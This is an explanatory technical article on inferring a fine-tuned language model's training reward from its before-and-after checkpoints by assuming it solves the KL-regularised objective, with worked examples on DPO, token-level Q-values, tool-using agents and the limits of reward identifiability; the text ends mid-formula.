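# Inferring a Trained Model's Objective by Assuming It Is Optimal

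## Stating what the model is assumed to have solved

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a language model to a purpose, such as answering politely or solving mathematics problems. Developers sometimes release the versions of a model from before and after fine-tuning without saying what the training rewarded. Many fine-tuning methods aim at the solution of a written objective, and that solution has a known mathematical form. If an investigator with both versions assumes that the fine-tuned model has reached this solution exactly, they can work backwards from the model to the objective.

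The inference can be no more reliable than the assumption that the model is optimal, and people mean different things by "optimal".

### The objective

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any prompt, it gives each possible response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. A model viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses is called a *policy*. The term comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own actions. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model's weights saved at some point in training, and the *reference model* is the checkpoint from which fine-tuning starts.

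Training assigns each response a number, the *reward*, and adjusts the model to increase it. The reward may come from a reward model (a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of responses) or from a verifier (a program that checks whether an answer is right). Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in the standard set-up for language models, the reward applies to the whole response rather than to individual tokens.

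Reward alone makes a poor target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that unrestrained maximisation can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors. The usual remedy is a charge for moving away from the reference model. The *KL divergence* measures the movement. For a prompt $x$, a trained policy $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, it is

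$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right].$$

To estimate it, one draws responses $y$ from the trained model, computes the log-probability of each under both models, and averages the differences. The result is zero only if the two models agree completely, and it grows when the trained model often produces responses that were improbable before training. The difference for a single response, shown inside the brackets, is the *log-ratio*.

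Reward and charge together make up the *KL-regularised objective*:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to it. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) writes $\lambda$ for this coefficient, while others use $\lambda$ for its inverse, $1/\beta$. The coefficient can also change during a run. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the first project to apply RL from human feedback to language models set a target for the KL divergence, then raised $\beta$ when the policy overshot the target and lowered it when the policy fell short.

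*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives a toy example with five possible responses, to which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. A verifier gives a reward of 1 to the first three and 0 to the last two, so the reference model is right half the time and scores 0.5 on the objective. A policy that always produces the first response gets a reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the reference model is $\log 10$, or about 2.30. With $\beta = 0.455$, this subtracts 1.05 from the reward, so training the reference model into this policy would lower its score from 0.5 to −0.05.

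### How the training methods use it

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) uses no reward or penalty. The developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to make those responses more probable. Lambert shows that this amounts to minimising a KL divergence, but one averaged over the data, which measures how far the model is from them. The perfect solution is a model that reproduces the data distribution.

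Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage in a longer sequence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the classical version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which SFT is followed by training a reward model on human comparisons and then by RL against that reward model. The SFT checkpoint normally serves as the reference model for the RL stage. An investigator who compares the final model with the raw pretrained one therefore sees the combined effects of SFT and RL.

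*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) was the standard algorithm for the RL stage. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes a token more or less probable according to its *advantage*, which is how much more reward that choice leads to than the policy would get on average from that point. PPO estimates the advantage using an additional network that predicts the reward still to come. It also clips each update, so that moving far from the policy that generated the batch brings no further gain in the training objective. The separate KL penalty, which PPO subtracts from the reward token by token, limits how far the policy moves over the whole of training.

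*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which does not use the additional network. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. It puts the KL penalty directly into the loss, the quantity that training minimises. These differences change what training favours. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out that PPO's per-token KL penalty adds up over a response and so may penalise length. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all the sampled answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Two runs with the same reward and nominal $\beta$ may therefore push the model towards somewhat different policies.

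Many recent recipes omit the KL penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several projects that train with $\beta = 0$, which leaves reward as the only thing to maximise. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, removes the KL term from its reasoning stage to speed up improvement. The report also sets a parameter called $\beta$ to 2, but this is not the $\beta$ in the objective above. It bounds the mismatch between the probabilities that the training software and the sampling software compute. Most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Recipes for reasoning and for agents tend to drop it.

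Even where there is a penalty, the reference may not be the checkpoint the investigator has. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that some iterative variants of GRPO measure divergence from the current policy rather than from a fixed starting point. A long pipeline may also have no single reward or $\beta$ that describes the path from the first checkpoint to the last. GLM-5, for example, went through SFT, then RL on reasoning, on agentic tasks and on general behaviour, and finally distillation, in which the model learns to match the probabilities given by its own earlier checkpoints.

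*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model and no RL. It works on pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]\big),$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the log-ratio of response $y$ and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the log-ratio of the preferred response rises above that of the rejected one. In effect $\beta$ times the log-ratio takes the place of the reward model's score, a substitution that follows from the solution of the KL-regularised objective. When no SFT checkpoint is available to act as reference, Rafailov and colleagues make one by training on the preferred responses, and an outsider may never see that model.

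### Three meanings of "optimal"

When $\beta = 0$, the stated objective has no penalty, so "optimal" can only mean earning the highest reward, and the reference model plays no part. In the toy case, every policy that gives only the three correct responses earns the full reward of 1. A policy that always gives the same one ties with a policy that uses all three. There are infinitely many such optimal policies, and the objective doesn't favor any of them.

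For any $\beta$ above zero, the KL-regularised objective has a single best policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The backward inference assumes that the trained model has reached this optimum. In the toy case, with $\beta = 0.455$, the multiplier is 9 for a correct response and 1 for a wrong one. The probabilities become 0.18, 0.396, 0.324, 0.05 and 0.05, and the score is 0.73. This optimal model still gives a wrong answer one time in ten, so errors that remain after training are not evidence that training stopped short. Removing the wrong answers while keeping the correct ones in their old proportions would lower the score to 0.68, because the divergence penalty would increase by more than the reward.

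**Best policy that the model's weights can express.** The exact solution is the optimum over all probability distributions, but a real network can represent only some of them. Dymetman gives the example of three-token sequences and a verifier that accepts a sequence if the first token equals the last. If the model's choice of last token depends only on the second token, no setting of its weights can reproduce the assumed optimum, because the last token has to match the first. The best policy the model can express may be quite different. Dymetman calls this shortfall the misspecification gap, and calls the further loss when training fails to find the best expressible policy the optimization gap.

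Both contribute to the *optimality gap*, which is the objective's value at the assumed optimum minus its value at the real model. A developer who reports that a run converged is claiming at most that the optimization gap is small. The backward inference also requires that the weights be able to express the solution.

### What the assumption claims for each method

For a model trained with PPO or GRPO, assuming optimality means assuming that the optimiser fully maximised the stated objective. Caution is warranted even before any measurement, since *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* describes these algorithms as ways of approximating the objective's gradient, and *From Approximation to Emergence* calls PPO one approximate optimiser among others. The assumption also requires that the developers actually used the stated objective, with the same reference model and $\beta$.

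DPO's loss fits the log-ratio directly to preference data, and the model is by construction the optimal policy for the reward that its own log-ratio defines. This is as true after ten steps, when the model has learned almost nothing, as it is at the end of training, so knowing that a DPO model has "converged to the optimum of its reward" tells us very little. The open question is how well the fitted reward matches the preferences behind the data, which depends on how many pairs there were, which kinds of response they covered and how consistently people chose. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that the implied reward in its own comparison-based method shifts with every change in the weights, and that the identity linking policy and reward does not imply that training maximised any fixed score.

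SFT has no reward to maximise. One can still compute a log-ratio between the two checkpoints, but it reflects the difference between the training data and the text the reference model would have produced.

### What the inference is about

Three different things go by the name of the model's "reward" or "objective".

The **training reward** is the number that the developers' code computed during training, so a guess about it is right or wrong. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) uses $R^*$ for its training reward (the negative of a toxicity classifier's score) and $\hat{R}$ for the reward later reconstructed from the model's outputs.

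An **explaining reward** is any reward for which the observed model would be optimal. Provided that both models give every response some probability, $\beta$ times the log-ratio, known as the *implicit reward*, is always an explaining reward. This holds for an SFT model, a half-trained model or a model damaged by accident. When the goal is only to find an explaining reward, the assumption of optimality therefore cannot fail, and finding one is no evidence about how the model was produced. The assumption becomes a factual claim, which could be false, only when the investigator also claims that the implicit reward *is* the training reward.

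A **pursued goal** is an outcome that the model would adapt its behaviour to reach, even in unfamiliar circumstances. Saying that a model has such a goal is a claim about its inner workings, and the goal can differ from the training reward even when training succeeds.

Suppose that developers train a model against a toxicity classifier and it learns to avoid a few dozen insulting words. The training reward is the classifier's score on any text. A rule that penalizes only those words may explain everything the model does on ordinary prompts. Whether the model has any goal, including politeness, remains open. The literature does not always distinguish between the training reward, a rule that explains the model's behavior, and the model's goal. Joselowitz and colleagues write in one place of rewards that "guided the training process" and in another of the reward "that an agent is implicitly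 optimizing", but their comparison of $\hat{R}$ with $R^*$ can check only the first description.

Investigators with a pair of checkpoints have three practical options. The first is to score chosen texts with both models and read the log-ratios as rewards. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) similarly derives implicit reward scores from two separately developed base models, Llama and Gemma. The second is *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a reward from behaviour. Joselowitz and colleagues use it by treating the fine-tuned model as an expert and fitting a reward that ranks its outputs above the original model's. The third is *model diffing*, which compares the checkpoints' outputs or internal activity to find what fine-tuning changed, and does not have to assume that the model is optimal for anything.

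## Solving the objective for the reward

The best possible policy for the KL-regularised objective can be written as a formula in terms of the reward. If training has reached that policy, rearranging the formula gives the reward. Rafailov and colleagues used both steps to derive DPO. The algebra is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a verifier.

### From the reward to the best policy

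Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. As a sum over possible responses, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta \log \exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}.$$

The sum now looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator do not add up to one. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution:

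$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta).$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy, with a score of $\beta \log Z$. Any other policy scores lower by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi^*$. This difference is the policy's optimality gap.

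The normalising constant $Z$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's responses. Rafailov and colleagues point out that estimating $Z$ takes a lot of computation even when the reward is known, because the sum covers every response the model could write. An investigator with only two checkpoints doesn't know the reward, so they can't compute the sum.

### From the policy back to the reward

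Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The first term is the implicit reward, which the investigator can compute. The second is the same for every response to the prompt. Here is a prompt with three possible responses and $\beta = 1$:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimum | Log-ratio |
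|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column adds up to $Z = 2.793$, and dividing each entry by that total gives the optimum. An investigator who saw only the two columns of probabilities could compute the log-ratios and find that C's is exactly 1 higher than B's and B's is exactly 1 higher than A's, which are the true differences in reward. Recovering the rewards 0, 1 and 2 requires adding $\log Z = 1.027$ to each log-ratio, and that number can't be computed from the probabilities. If the rewards had been 10, 11 and 12, $Z$ would have been $e^{10}$ times as large and the trained model would have been the same.

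A response can therefore have a negative log-ratio even if training rewarded it. Response B earned a positive reward, but its probability fell from 0.300 to 0.292. At the optimum, a response becomes more probable only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z$, which depends on the other responses available. A negative log-ratio means that the response's reward was below this threshold.

On the reference model's own responses, the average log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence of the reference from the trained model, so it must be below zero once the two models differ (it is −0.327 in the example). Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) use this fact in *From r to Q* to explain why DPO often makes preferred responses less probable. Developers commonly make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble samples from the reference, and their average log-ratio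 has to fall. When the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model this way to summarise Reddit posts, the log-ratios of preferred and rejected summaries both fell while the gap between them widened. Without the initial fine-tuning, the average log-ratio showed no clear trend, and it stayed above zero for preferred summaries.

DPO doesn't need $Z$ because it uses only differences between rewards. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards. When the formula for $r$ is substituted, the two $\beta \log Z$ terms cancel. In the example, the log-ratios alone give a 73% probability that a person would prefer C to B. The terms also cancel for rankings of several responses, which is how *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* can train on partial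 orderings of programs.

Rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that exactly one reward in each such family has $Z = 1$ on every prompt. This is the implicit reward. Its level is therefore a mathematical convention and carries no information about the scale on which the developers' code scored responses.

### When the formula applies

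The derivation divides by $\beta$, so $\beta$ must be above zero. For recipes without a KL penalty, Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, argue that clipping can replace the penalty. They show that if training keeps the ratio of new to reference probability within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of 1 for every token, the KL divergence is at most about $\varepsilon^2/2$. This is weak support for using the inversion. PPO's clip limits change relative to the policy at the start of each batch, but the investigator's reference checkpoint may be thousands of batches earlier. Under a hard cap on the ratio, unlike under a penalty, the best policy pushes nearly every response to the upper or lower limit, so the log-ratios would separate high-reward responses from low-reward ones without showing how far apart their rewards were. A cap also provides no $\beta$ for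 converting log-ratios into rewards.

The two models must also have the same support, meaning they give positive probability to the same responses. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, any policy that might produce it has an infinite KL divergence from the reference. The optimal policy therefore never produces that response, whatever its reward, and the log-ratio is undefined. Ordinary checkpoints meet the same-support condition because a language model's output layer gives every token some probability. Sampling settings that discard unlikely tokens can break it, so the investigator should score text with the models' full probabilities.

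$Z$ must be finite, which it always is when rewards are bounded or response length is limited. It can be infinite when the reward grows with length and length is unlimited. For example, a model might have one response of each length $n$, with reference probability $2^{-n}$ and reward $n$. With $\beta = 2$, the sum for $Z$ converges and a best policy exists. With $\beta = 0.5$, the sum is infinite, and shifting probability toward longer responses can raise any policy's score.

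The network must also be able to express the optimum. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) state this assumption explicitly in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*.

Finally, the objective averages only over the training prompts, so an optimal model can behave in any way on other prompts. An investigator who probes the model with new prompts is relying on how the network generalises, which the algebra does not constrain.

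### One token at a time

So far the formula has treated each response as a single choice, but models generate responses one token at a time, and an investigator would like to know which tokens training favoured. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues describe generation as a series of decisions. The *state* $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far, the *action* $a$ is the next token, and the next state $s'$ is $s$ with that token added. Any token can receive a reward $r(s,a)$, although in ordinary RLHF only the last one does.

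The *value* of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the best score that any policy can expect from there on, counting future reward and subtracting future KL charges. A finished response has a value of zero. The *Q-function* rates a particular next token in a given state:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + V^*(s').$$

Repeating the earlier derivation at a single state gives the best policy for the next token:

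$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right).$$

A language model's token probabilities have the same form. Its last layer gives each token a raw score, called a *logit*, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales the results to sum to one. This is why Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues interpret a DPO model's logits as a Q-function. If the softmax divides the logits by a temperature of $\beta$, the logits are Q-values of the best policy for some reward. At the usual temperature of 1, the Q-values are $\beta$ times the logits.

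Any language model's logits can be read as Q-values, whether or not it was trained with DPO, just as an implicit reward can be computed for any model. Adding the same number to all the logits at one point in the text changes the Q-values and the rewards implied for individual tokens, but not the model's probabilities. If that shared level were meaningful, the investigator could recover each token's reward, because Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that in pure text two different token-level rewards cannot have the same Q-function. Their proof works back from the ends of all possible responses to the first place where the rewards differ. The rewards after that place are identical, so the Q-values there must differ too. The proof requires that the text never return to an earlier state, which is true because the text only gets longer.

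Probabilities do determine the log-ratio. Combining the two equations above gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

A token's log-ratio thus mixes its own reward with the change in value that it brings about. Over a whole response, the changes in value nearly all cancel. The value of the text after the first token enters with a plus sign in the first token's equation and with a minus sign in the second token's, and the same happens at every later step. What remains is

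$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the prompt. Its value $V^*(s_0)$ is the same number as $\beta \log Z$, so the token-level and whole-response formulas agree.

The three-response example shows the difference between reading tokens and reading responses. Let A be the single word "No", B "Yes, maybe" and C "Yes, certainly". The reference model begins with "No" or "Yes" with equal probability, and follows "Yes" with "maybe" 60% of the time and "certainly" 40% of the time, so A, B and C keep their probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Rewards still come only at the end of the response. The value is 1.027 at the prompt and 1.523 after "Yes".

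At the optimum, the word "Yes" has a log-ratio of 0.496, although it earns no reward itself, because it leads to the better responses. "Certainly" has a log-ratio of 0.477 and "maybe" one of −0.523, even though a response ending in "maybe" earns a reward of 1. Adding the log-ratios of the two words in each response gives 0.973 for C and −0.027 for B, as before. These totals reliably indicate differences in reward between complete responses. The log-ratios of individual words depend on what the model could have written next, so a high log-ratio for a token does not show that the reward function depends on that token.

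Xie and colleagues extend the identity beyond plain text to any process in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The model need not be able to predict that result, so the cancellation still holds when the model uses a calculator or a program that always gives the same output for the same input.

### Tools and users that reply unpredictably

Many language models now act as agents that call tools, browse websites or talk to users over several turns. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suggest web browsing and multi-turn conversation as promising extensions of their analysis. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) objects that the Q-function result depends on predictable transitions and so does not carry over to dialogue, where a person's next question can be highly random. Xie and colleagues also warn that the identity no longer holds for each individual episode when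 outcomes are random.

Oh and colleagues write out what changes. If a tool or user can reply in several ways, the value of the next state becomes an average over possible replies, written $\mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{t+1})]$:

$$r(s_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(s_t) - \mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{t+1})].$$

In the sum over an episode, one equation subtracts the average value over all possible replies, and the next adds the value after the actual reply. These generally differ, so the episode's total reward is $\beta$ times its summed log-ratio, plus the starting value, plus a luck term, which is the total amount by which the values after the actual replies exceeded those averages.

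Suppose an agent can either search for a file or guess its contents, and the reference model does each half the time. A search finds the file half the time and otherwise returns an error. The reward is 2 for finding the file and 0 for an error or a guess. The agent makes no further choices after the tool's reply. Searching therefore has an average reward of 1, and with $\beta = 1$ the best policy searches 73% of the time.

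The log-ratio is 0.380 for searching and −0.620 for guessing. Episodes with a successful search and a failed search have the same total log-ratio, because the agent did the same thing in both, but their rewards are 2 and 0. A failed search and a guess have the same reward, but their log-ratios differ by 1, so adding a constant to the log-ratios cannot give the rewards of all three episodes.

The best policy still has a closed form when the model uses tools. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) derives it by working backwards. When a model may call a tool once, the derivation starts with the best policy for what follows the tool's reply, then uses the resulting value to solve for the best policy before the call. At each stage, the best policy is again the reference policy reweighted by an exponential.

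The same approach shows what the log-ratio measures in an unpredictable environment. Oh and colleagues define the Q-function without the reference term, as the immediate reward plus the average value of what follows:

$$\tilde{Q}^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')].$$

Choosing an action is now the same problem as choosing among responses A, B and C, with $\tilde{Q}^*$ in place of the reward. The solution has the same form, its normalising constant gives the value of the state, and taking logarithms gives

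$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = \tilde{Q}^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage, which for the search is 1 − 0.620 = 0.380. The result requires a positive $\beta$ and a reference model that gives every action some probability, but no knowledge of how the environment behaves, because $\tilde{Q}^*$ already averages over replies. It also requires the exact optimum. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the near-optimality of public models is "barely falsifiable", because outsiders rarely know the full training configuration.

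This advantage differs slightly from the usual one. Oh and colleagues describe it as the merit of an action relative to the average action, but the value in the formula also subtracts the KL penalty. The trained policy's average advantage in a state is therefore above zero and equals $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference in that state. In the search example, the average is 0.11. An action whose probability training left unchanged has a log-ratio of zero, so it is worse than the trained policy's average action.

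All these results assume that training penalised the KL divergence of each action choice. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) instead penalises differences in how often the trained and reference policies reach each combination of state and action. The normalising constant is then the same in every state, but it enters once per step, so it does not cancel directly between episodes of different lengths, and the method has to reweight the steps by episode length. Applying the standard formula to a model trained this way would invert the wrong objective.

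### What an auditor gains and loses

An auditor who reads the log-ratio as an advantage can judge an agent's decisions separately from its luck. The failed search gets the same credit as the successful one, which is appropriate if the question is whether training favoured searching. Oh and colleagues add that the advantage removes the effect of the situation's difficulty. A careless action in an easy position may lead to more reward than a good action in a hopeless one, so advantages are easier to compare across steps than rewards.

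The advantage can also be computed for actions the agent did not take, since both models assign a probability to every possible token. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) uses the log-ratio between a DPO model and its reference as a training signal for every token in the vocabulary, whereas PPO typically has an advantage only for the token it sampled. Luck cancels out over many episodes, so if two ways of acting start from the same point, the difference between their average total log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, equals the difference between their average rewards.

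The auditor can no longer tell which events earned the reward. Suppose the same agent had been trained with a reward that gives 1 for making a search and nothing for finding the file. Searching would still be worth 1 on average, so the best policy and all the log-ratios would be the same as before. The two checkpoints therefore can't show whether the agent was rewarded for finding the file or for searching. In plain text, all the rewards that fit the two models give the same difference in reward between any two complete responses. This is no longer true when replies are unpredictable. The original reward gives 2 for a successful search and 0 for a failed one, while the alternative gives 1 for either.

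The advantage also depends on the training environment. If the tool had found the file 90% of the time, the best policy's log-ratio for searching would have been 0.540 instead of 0.380, with no change in the reward. If an auditor finds that one agent has a stronger tendency to search than another, the reason may be that it was trained with a more reliable tool.

These losses matter much less to someone who wants to train another model, because using the optimal advantage as the reward leads to the same best policy in the same environment. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a related problem in learning from human choices. If people judge behaviour by how far it falls short of the best available action, a method that assumes they are adding up rewards will learn the optimal advantage instead of the reward. The paper investigates why such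 methods still tend to work well in practice. Their success gives an auditor little reassurance, since a recovered score can train a good agent without being the reward that trained the original. The difference appears when the environment changes. If the search tool stopped working, the reward for finding files would no longer favour searching over guessing, but an advantage learned in the old environment still would.

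## Finding what an exact optimum leaves undetermined

Even if training succeeded perfectly, so that the model is the exact optimum of a KL-regularised objective, two checkpoints leave much of that objective undetermined. We also cannot confirm from the checkpoints that the model was trained on an objective of this kind.

### Any two models fit the formula

Any two models $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the same support have an implicit reward for which $\pi$ is exactly optimal, however the models were produced. The optimal policy for this reward multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$. This factor equals $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the product is $\pi$ and the optimality gap is zero.

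*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* uses this freedom deliberately, deriving the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. When the prompt asks for the greatest thing ever in one word, a weighted version of the log-ratio ranks "Freedom" highest and "Love" lowest, apart from a formatting token. The difference between the models is real, but nobody trained Gemma on a reward for "Freedom". If the two models swap roles, every log-ratio changes sign, and Gemma becomes the exact optimum of the opposite reward.

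The fit never fails because it has as many unknowns as equations. For a prompt with $n$ possible responses, a reward has $n-1$ independent differences between responses, and two models supply exactly $n-1$ differences between log-ratios, so no data remain to test the formula. The formula becomes testable only when the investigator adds a restriction that the log-ratios could violate.

One such restriction is to assume that the reward has a known form. If a verifier gives only 0 or 1, then on each prompt the log-ratios can take only two values, which must differ by $1/\beta$. In Dymetman's toy case, the optimum has a log-ratio of 0.588 for correct responses and −1.609 for wrong ones, a gap of about 2.2. On an easier prompt, where the reference model is right 90% of the time, the values would be 0.093 and −2.104, but the gap would be the same. A model whose gap varied between prompts could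 not be the exact optimum for any such verifier.

Assuming that the reward follows a simple rule can also let an investigator make predictions. The rule "subtract a fixed amount for each exclamation mark" has one free number, so an investigator who has fitted it to a few responses can predict the log-ratio differences among thousands of others. The same rule must hold across prompts, because an investigator who can choose a new reward for each prompt can fit anything, and success on one prompt is then no evidence about the next. These restrictions have to come from knowledge about the training, because the checkpoints do not provide them.

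### Four changes that leave the model the same

Even if the developers did use a KL-regularised objective, many different rewards would have produced the same model.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt leaves the best policy unchanged. An investigator can therefore compare the rewards of two answers to the same medical question, but cannot learn whether medical answers earned more than cooking answers. This rarely matters when the model has no influence over its prompts, but in a conversation its replies affect what the user asks next. If training scored each turn separately, the investigator cannot tell from the log-ratios whether steering users towards medical questions would have raised the reward.

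The scale of the reward is also undetermined, because the optimum depends only on $r/\beta$. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 with $\beta = 1$ give the same model as rewards of 0, 10 and 20 with $\beta = 10$. A large log-ratio may therefore reflect a strong reward or a weak penalty. Knowing $\beta$ removes this ambiguity, provided that the investigator checks how $\beta$ is defined. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, $\beta$ multiplies the reward inside the exponential, so it is the inverse of the $\beta$ used here. To recover the reward under that definition, the investigator must divide the log-ratio by $\beta$, although the paper's formula for the implicit reward multiplies by it. Both calculations rank the responses in the same order.

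*Potential shaping* changes the rewards of individual steps. It assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward. Under the definition that Skalse and Abate (2023) give in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the new reward

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} - \Phi(s) + \gamma\,\Phi(s').$$

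The *discount factor* $\gamma$ multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay, and it equals 1 in the equations above for text. In this example, the responses "No", "Yes, maybe" and "Yes, certainly" earn 0, 1 and 2 at the end. The table compares these rewards with two reshaped versions. The first gives the state after "Yes" a potential of 5 and all other states 0. The second uses each state's value as its potential, which turns the rewards into the log-ratios (with $\beta = 1$).

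| Reward for each word | "No" | "Yes" | "maybe" | "certainly" | Totals for the three responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Potential of 5 after "Yes" | 0 | 5 | −4 | −3 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Value as potential | −1.027 | 0.496 | −0.523 | 0.477 | −1.027, −0.027, 0.973 |

All three rewards have the same best policy. Someone who saw only the second row might conclude that the developers punished the word "certainly".

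When a tool can reply in several ways, reward can also move between the replies without changing any action's average reward. Skalse and Abate call this *S′-redistribution*, after the usual symbol for the next state. For the file-searching agent, a reward of −8 for finding the file and 10 for an error has the same average as the original 2 and 0, so the best policy would be the same. The log-ratios therefore fit both an agent rewarded for finding files and one rewarded for failing to find them. The reward for a reply that never occurred in training, such as "permission denied", can be anything.

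Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Adding a constant per prompt is a special case of potential shaping, so none of these four changes affects which of two policies gets more reward in the training environment.

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the ambiguity left by each source of data with the ambiguity that a later task, such as training a new policy, can tolerate.

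### What disappears without a penalty

If $\beta = 0$ and the model is exactly optimal, its behavior reveals only which responses are best. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for responses A, B and C, the optimal model always gives C. It would do the same if the rewards were 1, 0 and 2, or 1.99, −500 and 2. These rewards no longer all rank policies the same way, because always giving B is better than always giving A under the first set and worse under the other two. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that even a constant reward fits, because it makes every action optimal.

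The penalty keeps the inferior responses measurable. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal model still gives A and B some of the time, so we can infer the differences in reward from their probabilities. A model trained without a penalty may also have finite log-ratios for inferior responses, but only because it has not reached its optimum.

### A perfectly observed policy and the wrong reward

Cao and colleagues determine how many rewards fit an agent that makes decisions over many steps. Their agents receive a bonus for spreading probability across actions, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. If $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus and $v$ assigns any number to each state, the observed policy $\pi$ is optimal for the reward

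$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

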